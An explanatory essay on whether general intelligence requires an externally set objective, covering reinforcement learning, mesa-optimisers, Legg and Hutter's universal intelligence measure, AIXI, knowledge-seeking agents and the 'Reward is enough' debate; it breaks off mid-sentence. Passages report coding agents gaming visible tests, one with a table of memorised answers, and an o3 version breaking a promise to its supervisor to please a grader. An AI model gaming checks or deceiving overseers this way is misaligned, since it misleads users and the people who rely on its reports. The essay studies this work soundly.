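# Does general intelligence need an externally set objective, or is learning from internal reward enough?

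## Objectives, rewards and optimisers, and what counts as external

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and surroundings, as people do. Engineers have mostly built capable machines by optimisation, which means choosing a measure of success, such as games won or words correctly predicted, and letting a learning procedure adjust the machine until it scores well. Animals seem to learn without being given a score. A young squirrel's own nervous system makes food pleasant and injury painful. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a system needs an objective from outside to become generally intelligent, or whether learning from rewards that arise inside it is enough. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "external" and "objective" each have several meanings.

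### Agents, rewards and training

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard picture. A learner, called the agent, interacts with everything else, called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives a new observation and a number, the reward. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base to recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

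The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each situation, it gives the probability of each action. A good policy does not chase the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones usually counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward matters. At 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a return of 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Value is different from reward. For example, the can robot gets no reward on its way to the charger, but the trip ends in a state of high value, so a robot that has learned good value estimates will go there.

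Modern policies are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Training changes the parameters in small steps. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) describes the usual method for learning from reward, which climbs the slope of the expected return $J(\theta)$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta J(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

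Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For each action tried, the update rule finds the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely, and makes that change in proportion to the return the action leads to. Language models that learn to predict the next word also take gradient steps, but to reduce prediction error. In both cases, training uses the return or the prediction error to change the parameters, but the finished network need not represent it. If an engineer deletes the reward code after training, the network will behave as before.

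### Two senses of "optimiser"

People call both the training procedure and some of its products optimisers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term for a system that searches internally, through plans, outputs or parameters, for whatever scores high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because the designer searched for a cap that would keep water in the bottle and the cap itself does no searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, but according to the paper an ordinary image classifier generally is not, although optimisation shaped every part of it.

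A trained network could still turn out to be an optimiser itself, if searching helped it score well during training. Its objective would come from training, which keeps one that worked, rather than from a programmer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would score the same in these mazes, but could score differently if a door were blue. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) add that this can happen with any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including next-word predictors.

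In 2019 this was mostly conjecture. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) then found learned planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit world model (a model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions) and learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity, square by square, where it would later push a box. The predictions formed routes between boxes and targets, and the network revised routes that turned out to be blocked. Editing these internal plans changed its moves accordingly. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), located the planning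 process and a learned value function in a Sokoban network, and concluded that mesa-optimisers which act in a world do exist. That conclusion seems secure, but Sokoban is a small puzzle and the network was planning for what it had been rewarded for, so these findings are weak evidence of how often a learned goal departs from the trained one.

### Where the agent stops

Whether an objective counts as external depends on where one draws the line between agent and environment. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed reward maximisation as a sufficient basis for intelligence, counts only the decision-maker as the agent and everything else, including the agent's body, as environment. On this view, a squirrel's brain is the agent, and hunger is a signal from outside it. Sutton and Barto draw the line in much the same place, treating whatever the agent cannot change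 at will as external. They grant that an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but they still count that computation as external because it sets the agent's task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, thought the usual picture of agent and environment seriously misleading for comparisons with animals. They split the environment into an external part, the world beyond the skin, and an internal part, the systems inside the animal but outside the decision-maker. All reward signals come from the internal part. Food is in the external environment, but how rewarding it is depends on whether the animal is already full. They point out that if every reward signal comes from within, where the signal comes from cannot distinguish curiosity from hunger. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015)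 similarly objects that environments do not "give" rewards, and that some states are merely better than others, given the agent's goals and internal condition.

Many authors still classify rewards by location. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a reward extrinsic if it comes from the environment or from objects external to the agent. By that definition, all of a squirrel's rewards are extrinsic if we use Silver's boundary, but none are if we move the boundary out to the squirrel's skin.

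We probably cannot simply find out where the boundary between agent and environment really is. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a program that processes raw data before the learner receives them. The program can be treated as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the optimal values generally differ between the two cases. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20°", and a reward function that equals zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. To decide whether a system *meaningfully* has a goal, an observer needs a further principle, such as whether describing the system in terms of goals helps explain what it does. This 2025 argument is philosophical, and it leaves room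 for some choices to be far more useful than others.

Since the question is about whole animals and machines, it is useful to draw the boundary around the whole system, such as a squirrel with its nervous system or a computer program with all the code that runs as part of it. Internal reward is then any reward signal computed inside that boundary. But where the reward is computed matters less than who set the rule for computing it and what information that rule uses. For example, an engineer could make a chess program's reward internal by copying the chess server's scoring code into the program, and the program would learn exactly as before.

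### Criterion, reward signal and goal

"External objective" can mean a standard for judging the system, a signal for training it, or a goal for it to pursue.

The external criterion is the standard by which someone or something outside a system scores or selects it. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, call it a performance measure and insist that outside observers set it, partly because agents can delude themselves about how well they are doing. The agent need not contain any statement of this standard. A calculator's square-root function, for example, is accurate to many decimal places without one. The reward signal is the number that a learning algorithm uses to change the system's behaviour. The pursued goal is what the trained system steers towards across different situations.

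| System | External criterion | Reward signal | Pursued goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | Reproductive success | Relief of hunger, pleasant taste | Nuts, and safe places to hide them |
| Go program | Beating whoever plays against it | Wins and losses against itself | Positions that its network rates as likely wins |
| Coding model | Software that does what the user wanted | Tests passed | Working software, or passed tests, or a grader's approval |

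Natural selection favours squirrels that leave descendants, but a squirrel need not be thinking about descendants when it buries a nut. Reward can also differ from bodily need. Singh and colleagues note that animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for them, and that well-fed animals will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. Humans diverge even further from what selection favours. Hubinger and colleagues mention the decision not to have children, though they compare evolution with machine training only as an analogy.

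The Go program AlphaZero received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended. KataGo, a similar open-source program, also learns by playing itself. Its network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search through possible continuations uses those estimates to pick a move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. One of them tricked KataGo, when it played without search, into passing early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Learning to win against itself had not taught KataGo to win against everyone, so the criterion and the reward signal clearly differ here. It is less clear whether KataGo's pursued goal differs too.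 KataGo picks moves that lead to positions its network rates highly, and some of those ratings were badly wrong. This could mean that it pursues high ratings rather than wins, but it could equally be a mistake about how to win.

Language models that write code often learn from unit tests, small automatic checks that a program does what it should. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) warns that models can exploit such rewards unless designers safeguard them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between passing tests and doing the job on 30 coding tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Every leading agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but worse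 on the hidden ones, and the gap in the worst cases grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The visible tests guided the agents' work but were not used to train them. Weaker models also had larger gaps, so some of the shortfall is probably due to inability.

None of this shows what goal a model pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking, which means choosing actions according to what one believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and changed what they believed about the grader by training copies further on invented documents about what it rewards. A late version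 broke a promise to its supervisor in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so reward-seeking in this model grew as training went on.

### Kinds of internal reward

Internal rewards differ in how closely they depend on the world. Built-in rewards, such as relief from hunger, depend on it most directly. They respond to events by a rule fixed before the agent starts learning. A squirrel can relieve its hunger only by finding something to eat, unless an electrode stimulates its brain.

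Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's learning, experience or control, such as how surprising an observation was, how new a place is, or how many different outcomes the agent can bring about. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, which is hard to explain by hunger. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, works through a measure of control called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of action can carry into what happens next. In the middle of an open grid, four possible moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is two bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment is about 1.6 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment will therefore prefer the middle. This reward depends on the layout of the world, but it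 doesn't single out any particular event, such as a meal, as good.

Self-scored reward is calculated only from a model's own outputs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes two main forms for language models. One rewards the model for being confident in its answer. The other samples many answers to the same problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. If the majority is wrong, the wrong answer earns the reward, and nothing in the calculation can reveal the error. A verifier is a procedure outside the model, such as a compiler or a proof checker. Its result does not depend on what the model believes, so it can reveal the error.

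Researchers don't agree on what makes a reward external. Belikov calls a reward intrinsic if the agent computes it only from what it observes during its lifetime, but He and colleagues require the model alone to generate it. If a model earns reward for correctly predicting the next word of ordinary text, He and colleagues class that reward as external because the text supplies the right answer. It can count as intrinsic under Belikov's definition because the model observes the text. Singh and colleagues reject a sharp line between intrinsic and external rewards. Hunger and curiosity, in their account, both became rewarding because they helped animals reproduce, and they differ only in how directly they helped.

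### The question in three versions

With these terms, the question of whether general intelligence needs an external objective becomes three questions. Does it need an external criterion, meaning a standard outside the system used to score it or determine which systems survive? Does it need an external reward signal, meaning a number from outside the system that changes its behaviour, such as a game score or test result? And must someone or something outside the system give it the goal it ends up pursuing?

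A system's criterion of success, its reward signal and its goals need not all come from outside, even if one of them does. Natural selection applied an external criterion to our ancestors, yet a child's reward signals arise in its own body, and it may grow up to pursue goals that nobody assigned. A coding model receives its reward signal from outside but may still pursue something other than what its developers intended. An engineer who builds a robot to learn from curiosity puts the reward signal inside the machine, but also writes the rule that computes it, probably with some standard of success in mind.

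## Measuring intelligence by success at objectives

An external criterion of general intelligence has to specify what counts as success and on which tasks. The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed definitions by psychologists and computer scientists and settled on an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed as a formula. This definition seems at first to answer the question in favour of external objectives, since an agent has no score until someone supplies the goals.

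### From goals to a score

Legg and Hutter first had to decide how the agent would learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs, cats and most machines. So they used the standard reinforcement learning set-up, with rewards between 0 and 1 that come from the environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice from the results if they are biased and change its guess.

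An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. It includes the goal, because it determines what earns reward. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is a weighted sum over environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. Because this total is bounded, the formula needs no discount rate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity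 halves an environment's weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Suppose that only three environments count, and that their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist does very well in the first and badly in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Agent | Reward in A (weight 0.5) | Reward in B (weight 0.25) | Reward in C (weight 0.125) | Score |
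|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist, because the specialist's best environment is also the simplest and so has the most weight. A specialist in something complicated scores much lower. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess and chess has a small weight.

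### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter (2000) set out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. He combined two older theories. Decision theory tells an agent how to act when it knows the probabilities. Solomonoff induction, named after Ray Solomonoff, tells it how to predict when it doesn't know them, but only if it cannot influence events. AIXI works like this:

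1. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
2. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what just happened. Hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight.
3. For each possible action, it works out how the future could go under every hypothesis, assuming that it will keep choosing well, and averages the total reward using the current weights.
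4. It takes the action with the highest average and goes back to step 2.

For example, suppose two hypotheses have predicted everything so far equally well, and their programs are 10 and 12 bits long. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI has one action left. Pressing a button would give a reward of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while pulling a lever would give 0.3 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The expected reward is 0.4 for the button and 0.42 for the lever, so AIXI pulls the lever, even though the button is better under the more probable hypothesis.

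Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general and the planning in step 3 would take far too long anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the measure as useful because it gives a continuous scale, and agents could in principle keep moving up it with more computing power and data.

AIXI's reward is external, since it comes from the environment with each observation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy still exists if this function is continuous. An agent like AIXI still needs some way to rank possible futures, but the ranking doesn't have to come from a reward channel.

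### Agents that seek only knowledge

One alternative is to rank futures by how much the agent would learn. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) argues that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it relies on a "teacher" who defines its tasks through rewards. Like AIXI, Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent considers all computable environments and plans ahead, but its only aim is to explore its world. By the earlier definitions, it runs on intrinsic reward.

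The 2011 agent seeks observations that it finds hard to predict, which works only in worlds without chance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a version that seeks information about which hypothesis is true. For a single action $a$, the expected information is

$$I(a) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{\mu(e \mid a)}{\xi(e \mid a)}$$

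where $w_\mu$ is the agent's current belief in hypothesis μ, $\mu(e \mid a)$ is the probability that μ gives to observation $e$ after the action, and ξ is the average of those probabilities over all hypotheses.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and two equally likely hypotheses. Under one hypothesis the first button always turns on a red lamp, and under the other it always turns on a green lamp. The second button flips a fair coin under both. Before pressing either button, the agent finds them equally unpredictable. But pressing the first gives it one bit of information, because the true hypothesis gives the lamp's colour a probability of 1 where the agent gave it ½, and $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$. Pressing the second gives it none, because both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the coin. Once the agent has seen the lamp, the 2011 version will flip the coin forever, which Orseau compares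 to staring at a detuned television in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. The 2013 version has nothing more to learn from either button.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that Orseau and colleagues proved that the value of either agent's policy converges to the best possible value in any computable environment without chance. The 2013 agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI generally learns only about those it takes. Orseau and colleagues add that their agent works in environments with chance, does not mistake noise for information, avoids traps it could never leave, and cannot easily cheat. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, found that a device that lets an agent fake its own inputs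 corrupts a reward-maximiser but not a knowledge-seeker.

These results show that an ideal agent can learn how its world works without any external reward, and in one respect can learn it better than AIXI does, but they do not show that the agent would be good at tasks. The agent values only information, so once it has learned exactly which lever gives a reward, it has no reason to keep pulling it. In an environment that rewards repeating a known action, it would probably collect little reward, and nobody has proved that it would score well on Legg and Hutter's measure. The theorems also describe what happens in the limit, with no deadline. The ideal agents are not computable, although Leike and Hutter showed that a program could approximate them by giving answers that eventually settle close to the right one, without ever indicating that they have settled. Orseau and colleagues also supplied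 the rule for valuing information, although that rule refers to no particular task.

Knowledge-seeking can also help an agent whose goal is external reward. BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore designed, explores as long as enough information is available, and otherwise acts to maximise reward as AIXI would. If it discounts later rewards suitably, the average gap between the reward it can expect and the most it could expect shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't achieve this because it explores too little. So in theory an internal reward can make an agent better at meeting an external criterion. The serious drawback is that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when, by its own estimate, doing so will very likely lose reward or be dangerous.

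### Does an intelligent system pursue what it is scored on?

Legg and Hutter's formula measures intelligence as success at objectives, but it doesn't imply that an intelligent system must be pursuing those objectives. The formula depends only on what an agent does, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they don't care how the agent works inside. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that a simple lookup table, which by most accounts isn't pursuing anything, can score as close to AIXI as one likes. The table lists AIXI's actions for a fixed number of steps and then repeats a single action forever. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so if the table is long enough, what happens after it runs out hardly matters.

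A low score also doesn't necessarily mean low ability. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises reward and so gets the worst possible score. It needs the same knowledge and planning as AIXI, and differs only in its goal. The score therefore depends on whether an agent tries to maximise reward as well as on its ability to do so. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but object that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a good reason not to try to measure such intelligence, but it doesn't show that an agent without an objective can't be intelligent.

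A weaker conclusion does follow: an agent that scores highly by learning must work out what earns reward and act on it, at least while the test lasts. If two environments differ only in that one rewards turning left and the other rewards turning right, an agent that ignores its rewards will behave the same way in both and do badly in at least one. The set E contains countless such pairs. A person who takes a dull test for a fee also works out what earns the reward and does it, but we learn little from the results about what that person does at home.

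*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, this definition also distinguishes a lookup table from an algorithm that gives the same answers.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs programs written in a particular language. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines' languages. But even one bit can reverse a ranking. If environment B in the table above needed three bits instead of two, the specialist would score 0.4875 and the generalist 0.45.

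Legg and Hutter knew about this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter proved that in the worst case it is as large as it can be. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to a "hell" hypothesis, under which any departure from the policy means zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as AIXI's other hypotheses combined, so no evidence ever counts against it. AIXI will therefore keep following the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is very low. In a game of predicting random-looking bits, it could stick indefinitely with a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing.

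The same construction undermines the score. An AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter admit that these machines are unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help with AIXI's failure to learn the best behaviour. It would not make the score less dependent on the machine, though. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

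These objections show that someone has to decide how much each environment matters, but they do not show that performance across environments is the wrong thing to measure. A tester has to make further choices because the measure is not directly computable and, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turning it into a usable test is not straightforward.

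### Learning, adaptation and prediction

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems, and reviews several alternatives to defining intelligence by reward. François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so a large stock of prior knowledge earns no credit. Chen objects that children often learn faster than adults, so this definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Comparisons of learning speed can also depend on the skill level chosen, since one student may reach 90% sooner and another may improve faster from there. Legg and Hutter's measure already gives some credit for fast learning, because an agent that learns sooner usually collects more reward. Chollet's definition also still needs an external criterion,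 because someone has to choose the skills, and Chollet would choose them by reference to human intelligence.

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers that Chen cites, 56% agreed with this definition, more than with any of the eight others. Wang treats adaptation as effort more than outcome, so an intelligent system can fail. Legg and Hutter had argued against including limited resources in the definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chen objects that adaptation covers too much, since bacteria adapt too. Wang's definition is probably the least dependent on an outside scorer, but a system that uses its resources well must be using them for some purpose.

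A third group of researchers equates intelligence with prediction. This definition seems to need no goals, because we can check predictions against what happens. However, as Chen notes, it would count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. It would also give two people who foresee rain equal credit, even if only one of them takes an umbrella.

### Reward as a definition

Chen also rejects defining intelligence as maximising reward, whether external or internal. The main argument against external reward uses the marshmallow experiment, in which children who put off eating a treat received more treats later. We tend to think waiting is the more intelligent choice, but Chen claims that a definition based on reward would favour greedy agents, because they maximise their reward at every stage.

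A definition of intelligence based on return favours greedy agents only if it discounts the future steeply, because the return includes later rewards as well as the next one. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and earn a larger one by sliding down on the next step. Over the first two steps, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64, while climbing and sliding earns 1/4. The greedy agent rests and gets a lower score. Steeper discounting can reverse such a result. Two marshmallows ten steps from now are worth about 1.2 marshmallows today at a discount rate of 0.95, but only 0.7 at a rate of 0.9, so an agent offered one marshmallow now should wait only in the first case. Whoever chooses the rate therefore decides how much patience counts. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one by capping the total reward, but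 each environment then determines how much its later rewards are worth.

Chen anticipates part of this reply, arguing that if we judge an agent by its final result, we can't tell whether it foresaw the outcome or was lucky. That is a fair criticism of a single test, but Legg and Hutter's score is an expected value over many environments. They imagine a man who gives a player $10 for each "Yes" but shoots the player at the thirteenth. An unintelligent player who happens to say "No" at that point survives. But the same answer loses money in the many simpler environments where "Yes" keeps paying, so this kind of luck doesn't raise the overall score.

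Chen's argument from preferences is stronger. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait for more of them. Similarly, a person may play a puzzle game for fun while a machine plays only for points, so their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as with AIXI's twin sister.

Chen argues against internal reward on the grounds that we can read it directly from a machine but can't easily measure it in a person, let alone compare the two on one scale. An agent might also stay in whatever state gives it the most reward, as in the "dark room" problem, where an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise never leaves an empty room. A laundry robot rewarded internally for washing might dirty clean clothes so that it can wash them again. That internal reward is hard to measure is a good reason not to define intelligence by it, but doesn't affect whether a system could become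 intelligent by learning from it. The laundry robot may be intelligent but have a badly chosen reward.

Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. What counts as a benefit can depend on the agent's own beliefs and desires. Under this definition, an intelligent agent still needs an aim, but nobody else has to set it.

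## The claim that maximising one reward is enough

Chen's definition leaves open where an agent's aim comes from. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2021 that it hardly matters what the aim is. They argue that in a complicated enough world, an agent needs general intelligence to maximise almost any reward. Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as naming the objects in photographs for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think a single reward could produce all of these abilities.

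### The argument in steps

The argument goes like this:

1. In a rich environment, an agent can collect as much reward as possible only if it has many abilities.
2. An agent that maximises reward there must therefore have those abilities.
3. The same abilities help with many different rewards, so almost any reward will do.

For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to tell good nuts from bad, carry them, choose where to bury them, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. None of these abilities needs its own reward. Silver and colleagues add that serving a single reward explains why the abilities exist and why they work together, which is hard to achieve when engineers build each one separately.

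"Reward is enough" also describes an agent that gets a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand how tides move stones. Later it may need to quarry new pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machines or start a company. Collecting pebbles is an unlikely goal to choose for producing intelligence, so if this reward is enough, most other rewards probably are too.

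Silver and colleagues claim that an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would learn grammar, because talking to people would help it collect more. This is stronger than the trivial claim that you can get a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, such as by giving +1 for every grammatical sentence. It also differs from the thesis that every goal can be written as a reward.

The claim depends heavily on the agent maximising its reward. An agent that wanders along a beach picking up pebbles earns some reward with few abilities, and only an agent that gets close to the maximum needs a company. The best policy also depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose it can pick up one pebble per step forever, or spend 100 steps building a machine that then collects 1,000 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, picking by hand is worth 10 and building the machine about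 0.27, so the agent should keep picking. With a factor of 0.99, picking by hand is worth 100 and building the machine about 36,600. So a designer would have to choose the discount factor carefully even if they picked the reward with little thought.

The agent also needs enough capacity. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second, so an organism can evidently reproduce successfully in the natural world without a brain. Silver and colleagues could answer that they mean the best an agent can do with the machinery it has, and a plant's is limited. That seems right, but it narrows their claim to agents that already have the capacity for intelligence.

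### AlphaZero

Their main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network looks at the position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to look ahead along promising lines, and the program picks a move that the search favours.
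3. The result of the game provides the only reward.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual result and its probabilities move closer to the search's choices. The improved network then plays more games.

Earlier Go researchers treated openings, tactics, endgames and the shapes that stones form as separate problems, and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned to handle all of them from wins and losses alone. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safely when ahead. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as keeping pieces mobile.

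This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce many connected skills. However, all of these skills are for board games, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the situations animals face. Even within Go, KataGo's defeats show that learning from wins can leave gaps in a program's skill.

### The separate conjecture about learning

The three steps describe an agent that already maximises reward, without explaining how to get one. Silver and colleagues therefore also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

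A lock with 40 switches that opens for only one setting illustrates the difference between maximising reward and learning to maximise it. An agent that maximises reward opens the lock at once. A learner that gets no reward until the lock opens has about 1.1 trillion settings to try, which would take around 17,000 years on average at one per second. The claim about maximisers could therefore be true even if nobody ever built a learner that came close to maximising reward.

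Silver and colleagues reply that learners don't have to rely on the reward alone. A learner can estimate the value of intermediate states, as AlphaZero does for unfinished games, so that a good position becomes a signal. It can also build a world model or watch what other agents do. These methods help when there are signs of progress along the way, but the lock gives none. But Silver and colleagues do not think prediction or imitation would be enough without reward.

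### Does the reward have to come from outside?

Silver and colleagues say that reward comes from the environment, but they count the agent's body as part of the environment, so a squirrel's hunger qualifies. In a footnote they also allow an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal, as long as the designer chooses it to serve that goal. They suggest that people learn in a similar way, with evolution supplying the baby's brain and an intrinsic reward guiding what it learns.

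The argument therefore allows the reward signal to come from within the system, provided the agent can raise its reward only by dealing skilfully with a complicated world. Hunger usually meets this condition, but a reward for a model's confidence in its own answers may not, because the model could maximise it by becoming certain of everything.

If almost any reward is enough, nobody has to specify an objective carefully to make a system intelligent, but someone would still have to do so to make it useful or safe. For instance, a system that excels at collecting pebbles might turn farmland into quarries. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, compare such a system to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips without limit. They argue that even if one reward is enough for general intelligence, it is not enough for an intelligence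 that shares human aims.

### Is the claim empty or false?

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the argument circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, use reward to measure success at those goals, and then say that maximising reward explains intelligence. Roitblat compares this to explaining that people become wealthy by accumulating money.

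The charge is fair against the second step, which is true almost by definition, because an agent that gets the most reward must have any ability needed to get it. But the first and third steps are claims about the world and could be false. For example, a pebble collector might be able to get nearly all the available pebbles without language. Silver and colleagues support these steps with plausible stories about squirrels and robots rather than measurements, so Roitblat is right that they offer little evidence.

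Vamplew and colleagues object that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives. Animals have to deal with hunger, thirst, pain and social norms, for example. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can combine several objectives by giving each a weight. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums cannot reach some solutions. Suppose a kitchen robot can work in three ways:

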